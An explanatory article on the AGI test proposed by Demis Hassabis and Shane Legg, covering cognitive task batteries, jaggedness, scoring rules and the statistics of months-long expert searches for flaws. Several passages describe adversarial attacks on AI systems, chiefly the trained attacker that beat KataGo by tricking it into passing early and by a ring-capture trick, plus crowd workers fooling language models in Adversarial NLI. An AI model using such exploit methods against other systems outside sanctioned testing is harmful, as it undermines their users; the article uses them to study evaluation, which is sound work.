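# Demis Hassabis's proposed test for AGI: thousands of cognitive tasks, then months of expert probing

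## What Hassabis proposed and where the idea came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system whose abilities are as broad as those of the human mind. Several large AI companies have made it their goal, but people in the field disagree about what the term covers and how to recognise AGI. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate for work on predicting the structure of proteins, has suggested a two-stage test. First, the system attempts a very large set of cognitive tasks that humans can do. Then specialists have a month or two to search it for an obvious flaw. Hassabis has described the test only in interviews, and the details vary from one to the next.

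The fullest description dates from July 2025, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Hassabis how anyone would know that AGI had arrived. Hassabis replied (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*) that a true AGI would have all the brain's cognitive capabilities and would have them evenly, unlike current systems, which are very good at some things and badly flawed at others. He said one way to check would be a "brute force" test of tens of thousands of cognitive tasks. The developers might also give the system to a few hundred leading specialists, "the Terence Taos of each subject area" (Tao is a celebrated mathematician), and allow them "a month or two" to find an obvious flaw. If they found none, he said, one could be "pretty confident" that the system was fully general.

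Hassabis offered this as a sketch. He said "maybe" when he introduced the experts, set no pass mark for the tasks, and did not explain what makes a flaw obvious. Fridman immediately objected that experts would get used to the system's marvels within weeks and then fixate on one defect, and that people have obvious defects too, such as his own halting speech. He suggested that a single astonishing feat might be better evidence than 10,000 tasks, something like Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in a 2016 Go match and which startled professional players. Hassabis agreed that he would want such feats as well, such as rediscovering relativity from everything written up to 1900 (the Einstein test), but he kept the blanket testing to check for gaps in the system's abilities. He did not respond to the point that a person facing the same two months of scrutiny would also fail.

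Two months earlier, Hassabis had described a looser version of the test, without the battery of cognitive tasks, on stage at I/O, Google's developer conference. The Singju Post published a transcript. He started from an experience familiar to most chatbot users, that one person could find an obvious flaw within minutes, such as a high-school maths problem the system couldn't solve or a basic game it couldn't play. Finding such a flaw in an AGI, he said, should take "maybe a team of experts" a couple of months.

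The two statements share a timescale but can lead to different conclusions. Suppose specialists find an obvious flaw in the seventh week. By the I/O standard, that is roughly how an AGI ought to behave, because the flaw took weeks of skilled work to find. By the standard Hassabis gave Fridman, the test has not provided the confidence that it would have if the experts had found nothing. He told Fridman only what would follow if they found nothing, and left open whether one flaw would rule the system out.

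A larger team also does more searching. Three hundred experts working for two months put in 600 person-months, or fifty years of one person's work, while a team of ten would put in less than two years' worth. The larger team might find flaws that the smaller one would miss.

In August 2025, Hassabis said on a Google podcast for developers that the average person shouldn't find a trivial flaw so easily, according to The Hans India's *Google DeepMind CEO*. In September, in remarks quoted by Futurism, he said that simple mistakes in school maths and counting "shouldn't be possible for a true AGI system". So between May and September, he went from saying that experts should struggle to find a basic flaw to saying that such flaws should not exist. These were offhand answers rather than revisions of a considered standard, and they all judge a system by how much effort it takes to expose a basic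 failure. Two months of full-time work is several thousand times as long as five minutes, even without counting the extra people searching.

### Shane Legg's two-part test

Shane Legg had already described both stages, and the reason for having two, in October 2023. Legg co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, is its chief AGI scientist, and helped popularize the term AGI. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, possibly more. He said that testing for it requires many different measurements across the breadth of what people do, plus a sense of how well people perform on each. But no collection of tests will ever be complete, he argued, because the set of things people can do is too large. So once a system has passed a suite that looks comprehensive, others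 should take "an adversarial approach" and search for things that people can clearly do and the machine cannot. When they can't find any, Legg said, "we're probably there". A gap might still exist in principle, but he was content to ignore it if nobody could find it with some effort.

Legg had earlier tried to measure intelligence without comparing agents with people. His doctoral work on universal intelligence scored an agent by its performance across a vast range of abstract environments, with simpler environments counting for more. But an environment's simplicity depends on the reference machine used to describe it (very roughly, the choice of programming language), and nothing in the theory determines which one to use. A different reference machine changes the weights and therefore the score. No computer can calculate the score exactly, either. Legg told Patel that he had come to see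 human intelligence in a human-like environment as the natural reference point. On this account, a battery of human tasks is a practical substitute for a mathematical measure that didn't settle which tasks matter most.

In December 2025 Legg gave a fuller version to Hannah Fry, the host of Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). Fry had listed some rival tests, including a fixed exam of 2,500 questions and a challenge to turn $100,000 into a million. Legg objected that someone could build a system that did every task in a fixed set and still failed at things almost anyone can do. His own test starts with a suite of perhaps thousands of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and the system fails if it falls short on any of them. If it passes, a team gets "a month or two or whatever" to look for something cognitive that people can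 typically do and the system can't, and if they find one example, the system "fails by definition". The team may look inside the system, which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes as full access to every detail.

Legg's verdict is therefore the harshest. The flaw found in week seven disqualifies the system, and so would one found on the last day. He is more lenient about what counts as a flaw, since he counts only failures at tasks people can typically do. His searchers are "a team of people", who don't have to be eminent.

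Hassabis had described parts of the test in earlier interviews. In July 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Demis Hassabis*, Fridman raised the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who converses with it in writing takes it for a person. Hassabis regarded Alan Turing's 1950 proposal as a thought experiment. He complained that Turing hadn't specified what the judge would know or how long the judge would have. People had since claimed a pass for a fairly ordinary program that fooled its judges by posing as a child. Hassabis preferred a general test on "maybe thousands, perhaps even millions of tasks", which would eventually cover the whole cognitive space. That answer contains only the first stage of his later proposal. The second stage would fill in the details he said Turing had left out, by using top experts as judges and giving them a month or two.

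Early in 2024, Hassabis told Patel in *Demis Hassabis* that the brain is "an existence proof that general intelligence is possible", which is the premise for using the brain as the measure of AGI. The better evaluations he asked for in that conversation were for deception and other dangerous behaviour. A year later he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that an AGI should show "pretty consistent, robust behavior" on all cognitive tasks. By May 2025 he had also proposed having experts probe the system.

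The order of these statements doesn't clearly show whether Hassabis or Legg had the idea first. Hassabis talked about a huge battery of tests in 2022, and Legg described the adversarial search in 2023. Hassabis mentioned the couple of months in May 2025, and Legg did in December. They have been colleagues since they founded DeepMind in 2010, and at I/O Hassabis said that he perhaps needed to write something about AGI with Legg. It seems more likely that they share the idea than that one borrowed it from the other.

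### Two bars for general intelligence

The two men differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. At I/O, Hassabis complained that people were confusing AGI with what a typical person, or 90% of people, can do. He granted that this milestone matters a great deal for the economy and for products, and suggested calling it "typical human intelligence". He uses AGI for "a more theoretical construct", meaning whatever the human brain can do as an architecture. A system would have to show the range of what the best humans in history did with that architecture. His examples were Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie. No one person did all of this, but they all had brains of the same basic design, so that design must be capable of it.

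Legg uses "AGI" for the lower milestone, which he sometimes calls minimal AGI. He argues that if the bar were lower, a system could count as AGI while still failing at things we expect of people, and that if it were much higher, many people would fail it, even though we consider people generally intelligent. What he calls full AGI includes the ability to produce new theories in physics and great symphonies, and is close to what Hassabis means by "AGI". The two could therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Legg told Fry that he often sees this when people compare forecasts, and that he sometimes agrees with their predictions and differs only over the word.

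What counts as a flaw depends on the standard. Being unable to do research mathematics is a flaw by Hassabis's standard but not by Legg's, since hardly anyone can do it. That would explain why Hassabis wants testers of Terence Tao's calibre in every subject, because an ordinary tester could not tell a subtle failure at the top of a field from a success. Yet the flaws he mentions are in school maths, counting and basic games, which typical people can manage, and nobody would call a failure to discover relativity an obvious flaw. So the two stages, as he describes them, seem mostly to test whether a system can do what typical people can. For the highest human abilities, he relies on a separate demand for invention, which he made to Fridman alongside the test and had already made to Kantrowitz that January.

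### Consistency and jaggedness

Hassabis uses "consistency" to mean a high floor, with no surprising weak spots across the whole range of cognitive tasks. The opposite is usually called jaggedness, where a system is very strong on some tasks but weak on others that most people find easy.

That word came into AI from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, September 2023), which reported a field experiment with knowledge workers. The paper described a frontier on which AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that look about as hard. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence", giving the example of a leading model that had got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, pointed Karpathy to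 it within three minutes, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it before. The Irish Times' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (2026) credits Karpathy with coining the phrase, while O'Toole thinks the paper probably inspired it. The observation itself is much older. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that machines could be superhuman at some tasks and struggle with seemingly basic ones.

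A person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that this does not hold for current AI. This jaggedness makes AI harder to test. An examiner who watches a student solve a hard equation can assume the student knows arithmetic, but would need to check an AI system's arithmetic separately. That is one reason to test a system on tens of thousands of tasks, and then have people look for failures the tasks missed.

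Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who also propose an index of jaggedness, compare a model with the profile of a human population, because people are uneven too. They count the model as smooth if its peaks and valleys fall where people's do. On that definition an unusual peak makes a model jagged just as a valley does, whereas Hassabis worries about the valleys. A system that matched typical people at everything and also spoke 150 languages would pass Legg's test but still count as jagged.

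Hassabis's usual example of a valley in AI performance comes from mathematics. In the summer of 2025, Google's Gemini model, using its Deep Think reasoning mode, performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. In August, Hassabis pointed out that the same model could still make mistakes in high-school maths. He repeated the point to Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast in December, adding that the models could not yet play a decent game of chess. He thought some of the failures had mundane causes. For example, a model that miscounts the letters in a word may never have received them as separate letters. He said engineers could fix such causes one by one and then see which failures remained.

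Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is less hopeful about that. Mitchell quotes him as saying that the models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and that the problem is very fundamental. Hassabis's view implies that the experts would eventually run out of flaws to find as developers fixed them, but if Sutskever is right, they could still find plenty after a developer had fixed every failure the cognitive tasks exposed.

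Mollick doesn't think jaggedness rules out AGI. In April 2025, he wrote that OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 could credibly count as a "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He described them as superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often takes human expertise to learn where they fail. Anyone who cares mainly about effects on work has little reason to wait for consistency, but Legg and Hassabis care about generality, which they think a system with basic gaps lacks.

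In September 2026, Hassabis and Legg launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI, with James Manyika of Google. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their opening essay uses Hassabis's definition of AGI, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The three directors wrote that current systems fail at some basic tasks and that they expected this to change soon. According to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion* (2026), they also conceded that the technology still lacked consistency and creativity. Hassabis had named the same two gaps when he talked to Fridman. Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived.

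## Stage one: building and scoring the battery of cognitive tests

Hassabis hasn't said which tasks belong in the battery, which people should set the standard, or how many failures he would allow. The closest thing to a detailed design comes from his own company. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg, proposed a way to compare AI systems with people across the whole of human cognition. They had to make the same three choices, though they don't present their design as half of a two-stage test.

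### Which tasks

Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning, resisting an impulse and switching approach). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic faculties. They based the list on research on human minds and expect to revise it as AI systems develop abilities that people lack. They consider only what a system can do, regardless of how it does it.

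A battery of 10,000 questions could still be narrow if they were all variations on school algebra. The builders can check coverage against the faculties, especially since Burnell and colleagues split them into dozens of narrower abilities. One is prospective memory, which means remembering to do something at the right moment. A battery assembled from popular AI benchmarks could easily leave it out. Morris and colleagues considered catalogues of work skills as another starting point. One European catalogue has about 14,000 entries, roughly the scale Hassabis has in mind, but they warn that such a long list is hard to interpret and that working life may change as employers adopt AI.

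Burnell and colleagues' list of ten faculties doesn't cover touch or smell in detail. They don't list creativity as a separate faculty because they doubt that anyone can isolate it and measure it objectively. Hassabis considers creativity one of the main things current systems lack, so a system could do well on all ten faculties and still fall short of what he means by AGI.

They set five conditions for the tasks. Each task should target a particular ability, so that a failure points to its cause. The tasks should be private, and an independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. Difficulty should range from what people find easy to the limits of human ability. Formats should vary, because a quirk in a task's layout may make a system do well or badly.

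Few existing tests meet these conditions. Burnell and colleagues found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, many of them public, but large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the paper, added executive functions to the list of gaps, bringing it to five of the ten faculties. The company offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those five through a contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions.

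*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, the winner of the executive functions prize. Turn Bench is a set of short games with a twist partway through. In one, the player either gathers gold by hand or spends several turns building a farm that will produce it, and then the goal changes. A small Claude model spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building. This is a clear lapse in executive function, which had few good tests. But the author doubts how much the scores mean, because a different prompt might produce better play and nobody has shown that success in these games carries over to real work.

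The framework is still mostly a plan, and nobody appears to have published a full ten-faculty profile of a leading model since it came out. *Gubernaut* (2026) applies the taxonomy to an add-on controller for AI agents, and claims measurements for only two faculties.

### Leaked questions and outside tools

The demand for private items addresses a problem that has damaged many AI benchmarks. If a test question appears in a system's training data, a correct answer may show only that the system has memorised it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and found signs of leakage in 13.8% of the questions overall and two-thirds of those in the worst-affected subject. Rewording the questions lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7 percentage points, and by nearly 20 in law and in ethics.

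Rewording the questions is therefore an easy check, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) recommends it. Keeping the questions secret is harder, because a company that runs its own model receives every question on its servers during the test, so they may not stay private after the first use. A battery meant for several systems over several years would need a steady supply of new questions, or an outside body that runs the models on its own machines.

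Builders also have to decide which tools the system may use. Hassabis has complained that leading models can't play a decent game of chess, but a model that can use a chess program will beat any human player. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate a model from the software around it, and because the brain has specialised parts too. They admit that this can spoil a test, since a question about a historical event no longer measures memory if the system can search the internet. They say the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools. That is fair, but if both sides had a chess program, the result would show little about how well either can play.

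Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter, treating web search as a workaround that can hide unreliable recall of facts and the lack of any lasting memory of the system's own experience. Even software that adds no outside knowledge can change a result drastically. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in a standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. The builders would have to fix the set-up for every task in advance. They should probably withhold search in tasks meant to measure memory and allow it where people would normally use it.

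### Which people

Burnell and colleagues would give the same tasks, with the same instructions, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary (high school) education. They require this because many real-world tasks depend on knowledge that people acquire through schooling. This baseline is close to Legg's standard of what people can typically do, but somewhat higher because it excludes adults with less schooling.

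Human data of this quality are scarce. Turn Bench's human data come from five people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes ReliabilityBench, which 189 residents of the United States and Britain took. But its published data contain nothing about individual participants, so nobody can use them to select participants by education or see how one person's scores vary from task to task.

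The size of the battery makes this problem worse. If each task took five minutes, one person would need more than 800 hours to do 10,000 of them, or about five months of full-time work, so different people would have to take different parts of the battery. The builders would then know how people typically do on each task, but not whether any one person could do all of them.

Fridman objects that people have obvious defects too. A good novelist may be very bad at mental arithmetic, but nobody concludes that the novelist lacks general intelligence. One reply is to score systems against a population baseline, as Morris and colleagues do, so that a system is not penalized for being weak where people in general are weak.

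The reply works for each task taken separately, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The system has to beat the median person on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would manage that. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the true figure is higher, but it must still be well below half. Burnell and colleagues write that such a system would match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the sample, but that is true only of each faculty separately.

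Under Hassabis's standard, the brain's architecture, Einstein's weaknesses don't matter because other people with the same kind of brain were strong where he was weak. The standard is consistent, but no sample of ordinary adults can represent it. Burnell and colleagues say that even a system in the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny, because a practical sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. A battery with their baseline could therefore test for Legg's minimal AGI, but it could only show that a system falls short of AGI as Hassabis defines it, not that it qualifies.

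### What counts as a pass

The simplest way to score a battery is to add up the results. Hendrycks and colleagues do this with their own test, and they define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten areas taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of human test results. Each area is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the figures now mainly show how fast scores rose.

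The separate scores also show weaknesses that a total hides. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 9 of the 10 points for general knowledge, but it got zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% with zero for memory storage and be badly impaired by what amounts to amnesia, so they recommend publishing the separate scores as well as the total. Hassabis would count such a system as a failure because he is looking for weak spots.

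Totals also depend on what the designers chose to count. Speed makes up a tenth of the score in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, and GPT-5 lost seven points on it. Burnell and colleagues also want to measure speed, but separately from the ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware. A slow but capable system would therefore look worse under the first scheme than under the second.

Burnell and colleagues would report a profile rather than a single total, showing what percentage of the human sample the system outperforms on each faculty. This is much better for finding gaps, but the score for a faculty may itself be an average. Suppose the memory section has 100 tasks, and a system beats nearly everyone on 95 of them but fails five that any adult can do. Its memory score could still look excellent. Those five failures are the kind of flaw Hassabis talks about, and someone has to check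 the results task by task to find them.

Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index measures how uneven a model's performance is across tasks. They first convert each result into a z-score, the number of standard deviations the model is above or below the human average, and cap it at 3 in either direction so that one superhuman skill doesn't dominate the index. The index is the standard deviation of these z-scores. With only two tasks, that is half the difference between the two scores.

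Their worked example uses a mathematics contest (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles. On the contest, people averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, a z-score of 1.99. On the puzzles, people averaged 64.2% and the model scored 41%, a z-score of −1.02. Half the difference between the two z-scores is about 1.50. The table gives the results for this model and its successor, with an imaginary weak system for comparison.

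| System | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Imaginary weak system | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |

Gemini became smoother from one version to the next, mostly because it improved at the puzzles. Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, and two tasks are too few to support any broader claim about either model. The baselines also don't match, because strong contest entrants set the mathematics average while a more ordinary group set the puzzle average. Most adults would score close to zero on the mathematics contest. Against that baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably hit the cap of 3, and its index would rise to about 2.0 with no change in the model.

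A deeper limitation is that the index doesn't measure overall ability. The imaginary system is far below the human average at everything, yet its index is a perfect zero. The index also treats unusually high and unusually low scores the same way. A system with z-scores of 0 and 2 gets the same index as one with −2 and 0, although only the second is below the human average at anything. Morris and colleagues intend the index to accompany a measure of the system's general floor, and Hassabis's idea of consistency depends more on that floor than on the index. A natural requirement would be that every z-score meet some minimum. If the minimum were the human average, Gemini 3 Pro would pass on these two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro would not.

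### How many failures to allow

Legg's rule is a floor of this kind with no exceptions, since a system that falls short of typical human performance on any task fails. In a large battery, chance errors alone make the rule almost impossible to satisfy. Suppose a system attempts 10,000 tasks that people can typically do and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, with independent results. It would fail ten tasks on average, and its chance of passing them all would be about 1 in 22,000 (0.999^10,000). To have even a 50% chance of passing them all, it would need to be right about 99.993% of the time, or make roughly one error in 14,000 attempts. Probably few people could do that, however easy the tasks.

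The rule may be meant less strictly. If each task is a type of problem with many examples, the system only has to match the typical human success rate. But chance still affects the score. Suppose people typically get 95 out of 100 examples right, and the system's true ability is the same. It will score below 95 about 38% of the time, so over 1,000 such tasks it would seem to fall short on about 380 despite being as good as people at all of them.

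One remedy is to give each task three times and count it as failed only if the system gets it wrong at least twice. The system that is right 99.9% of the time would then have a 97% chance of passing all 10,000 tasks. The test would still detect a real gap, since a system that gets a task wrong nine times out of ten would fail it about 97% of the time. But this rule is lenient towards unreliable skills. A system that gets a task wrong one time in five would usually pass it, even though people might well consider that error rate a flaw if the task were counting to ten.

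Google DeepMind researchers have instead used repetition to make a test harder. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 elementary prompts in families of four close variants. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single attempts. But when a model had to get every variant right on every repeat, those five succeeded on an average of only 85.8% of the families. The leader reached 92.4%, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong in their trials, so the exam overstates how often models fail at simple things in general. Even so, no model they tested would pass under Legg's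 rule on these prompts.

Another remedy is a statistical threshold that counts a shortfall only when it is too large to attribute to chance. The usual research standard, a 5% chance of a false alarm, is far too loose here because it would produce about 500 false alarms over 10,000 tasks. A stricter standard needs more data for each task. To be 95% confident that a system fails a given task less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester would need to see about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. The whole battery would then require 30 million attempts, which is feasible for software but not for the people who provide the human baseline.

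The pattern of failures may be more informative than the number. The clean-sweep calculation assumes that failures are independent, but in *Humanity's First Exam* 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A system with ten failures scattered over 10,000 unrelated tasks seems to have only the occasional lapses anyone might have, while one that fails ten of the battery's twenty tasks about counting objects in pictures can't do that reliably. Legg's rule rejects both systems. If the aim is consistency in Hassabis's sense, there is a good case for forgiving the first system's lapses and failing the second system.

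## Stage two: months of expert search for flaws

The battery can only reveal failures at tasks its builders thought of, so in the second stage experts search for other failures. Hassabis and Legg have each described this stage in a few sentences, which leave most of the practical decisions open. An organiser would have to choose the experts, decide how long they get and what access they have, define what counts as an obvious flaw, appoint someone to settle disputes, and decide whether the developer may repair the system during the search.

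### How much a clean search rules out

Hassabis's "few hundred" experts might be 300 people searching for two months, the longer period he gives. If each works 160 hours a month, they search for 96,000 hours in total. Suppose they find flaws at a steady rate of r per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is then e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. At any rate above 3/T, they would have a better than 95% chance of finding at least one flaw. So if they find none, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/96,000, or one flaw per 32,000 hours. Ten experts would search for only 3,200 hours, and finding nothing would put the rate below about one flaw per 1,070 hours.

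One flaw per 32,000 hours is one in nearly 17 years of full-time work. A billion people using the system for five minutes a day would spend 83 million hours on it daily, so if they searched as well as the experts, they could still find up to about 2,600 flaws a day. The true number might be far lower, or zero, but the experts couldn't establish that from this search. To lower the limit to one flaw a day, the 300 experts would have to search for more than 400 years and find nothing.

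If the experts found one flaw in their 96,000 hours, the upper limit on the rate of flaws would rise only from one per 32,000 hours to about one per 20,000, but under Legg's rule that one flaw would be enough to fail the system.

The calculation assumes that the experts search independently. If they all start with the same well-known trick questions, and their work overlaps so much that it amounts to 30 people's, the limit rises to one flaw per 3,200 hours. Assigning one expert to each subject would reduce the overlap but leave less time for each subject. The only historian would have 320 hours, and if they found nothing, the limit for history would be one flaw per 107 hours.

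The assumption of a steady rate is weaker, because someone who discovers a new way of searching may quickly find what everyone else has missed for years.

### Who searches, and with what access

That happened with KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human. After its release in 2019, enthusiasts and professionals practised against it and used it to analyse their games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to beat it. This attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it. It first learned to beat a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind.

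The researchers blocked that trick and trained the attacker again. This time it learned to lead KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captured. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture. Even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to be much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97% of 1,000 games.

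The attacker was otherwise a poor player and lost to human amateurs. But a Go expert on the team studied its games, copied the trick without a computer's help, and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several leading Go programs. The case is old now, and KataGo plays only one game, but few systems have been both so far above human level and searched so hard for flaws.

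As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness in three years of public use. The billion users in the calculation would put in 96,000 hours in less than two minutes, but they would mostly be trying to get something done. The KataGo case suggests that such use can leave a serious flaw hidden for a long time.

The KataGo case also counts against relying only on the top experts in each subject, such as Terence Tao in mathematics. Go professionals had been using KataGo, but machine-learning researchers exposed the weakness, with training that would have taken one graphics processor about six years. A good team would include people who can automate a search, and they would need more access than a chat window provides. Legg's version of the test allows for this, since his searchers may look inside the system and do whatever they like. The organiser should then count attempts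 as well as hours, because one researcher can start a million automated attempts in a morning.

### What counts as a flaw, and who decides

KataGo's weakness was very hard to find but easy to recognise once found. "Obvious" in Hassabis's test should mean easy to recognise, because flaws that are easy to find would not take two months to find. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) use a similar standard in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, where they call a Go program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit.

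The organiser could count a failure against a general system only if the system fails repeatedly on fresh variants of the task and at least 18 out of 20 people succeed under the same conditions. The exact numbers matter less than choosing them in advance. The 20 people would be ordinary adults for Legg's standard, but they would have to be mathematicians for a failure in research mathematics, which would count only under Hassabis's standard.

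Someone other than the finder should check each claimed flaw. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, show how much difference this can make. They paid non-expert crowd workers to fool language models that are now obsolete. Each worker received a short passage and wrote a statement that the passage made definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The worker saw the model's answer immediately and could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If the model got it wrong, two other people checked the statement, and a third broke any tie.

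| Round | Apparent model errors | Confirmed errors | Average tries | Average time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |

The percentages are shares of all the statements workers wrote. Overall, the checkers did not confirm about half of the apparent errors. If a similar share of the experts' claims were mistaken, failing a system for a single flaw would be risky without an independent panel. A system in which experts found one flaw per 32,000 hours would also be a large improvement on these models, in which people found one every 283 seconds on average over the three rounds, or about 400,000 times as often.

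Checking was fairly easy here because there were only three possible answers. In harder subjects, the expert who reports a flaw may be the one who is wrong. Later in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview with Hassabis, Fridman described thinking a piece of AI-generated code was a mistake, then wondering whether he had missed a deeper insight. Hassabis pointed out that in games the result eventually shows whether a strange move was good. Historical interpretations and legal arguments have no such result to check against, so the panel may have to leave some claims undecided. The organiser needs to say in advance whether those count.

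### Repairs during the search

Developers will want to fix flaws as the experts report them. Nie and colleagues did something like this between rounds, training new models on the statements collected so far. Confirmed errors became less than half as common in the second round. In the third, they added news, fiction and other kinds of text to the Wikipedia passages used earlier. The error rate kept falling on Wikipedia passages but rose slightly overall, so some of the improvement may have been limited to familiar material.

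The attempts to repair KataGo went worse. In December 2022 its training began to include a small number of games that started with the ring trick already under way. The original attacker eventually lost all 50 games against one of the retrained versions. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, with about half as much computing as before, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different form of the same trick, even when KataGo looked much further ahead.

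Tseng and colleagues tested three more thorough repairs:

- More training on positions from known attacks. A new attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, which was looking very far ahead.
- Nine rounds in which KataGo and the attacker took turns improving. The final version of KataGo could beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but a freshly trained one won 81% of games, using less than 5% as much computing as KataGo's own training.
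- A different type of neural network, which turned out to have the same weakness.

A developer who fixed every reported flaw within days could finish the two months with all the reported examples working but the underlying weaknesses still there. Repairs also undermine the calculation, because hours spent testing one version don't count towards the next. If the developer changes the system after a month, only the remaining 48,000 hours apply to the final version, and finding no flaws in that time puts the rate below one per 16,000 hours rather than one per 32,000.

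The safest rule is to freeze the system during the search and restart the search after any repair, preferably with some new experts. But developers now release models so often that the frozen one could be out of date before the experts finish.

The freeze would also have to cover the software around the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. OpenAI responded with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes settings that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Zeng, Wang and colleagues got nearly full marks on the public games from existing models by changing only the software around them, as they report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026).

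It seems fair to let a developer choose the best set-up before the search begins. If the developer later turns on a setting because an expert has found a failure, that counts as a repair like any other.

### ARC-AGI, a search without a deadline

ARC-AGI-3 belongs to a series of puzzle sets begun by the AI researcher François Chollet. By Chollet's criterion, AGI has arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, has been looking for such tasks for years. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* that we do not have AGI as long as anyone can still find such problems. This criterion is very close to Legg's second stage, except that the search has no time limit.

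The first set, from 2019, had about 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver works out a hidden rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, but AI made little progress for five years, until reasoning models arrived in 2024. ARC-AGI-2 used more complicated rules. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the foundation's contest on this set rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

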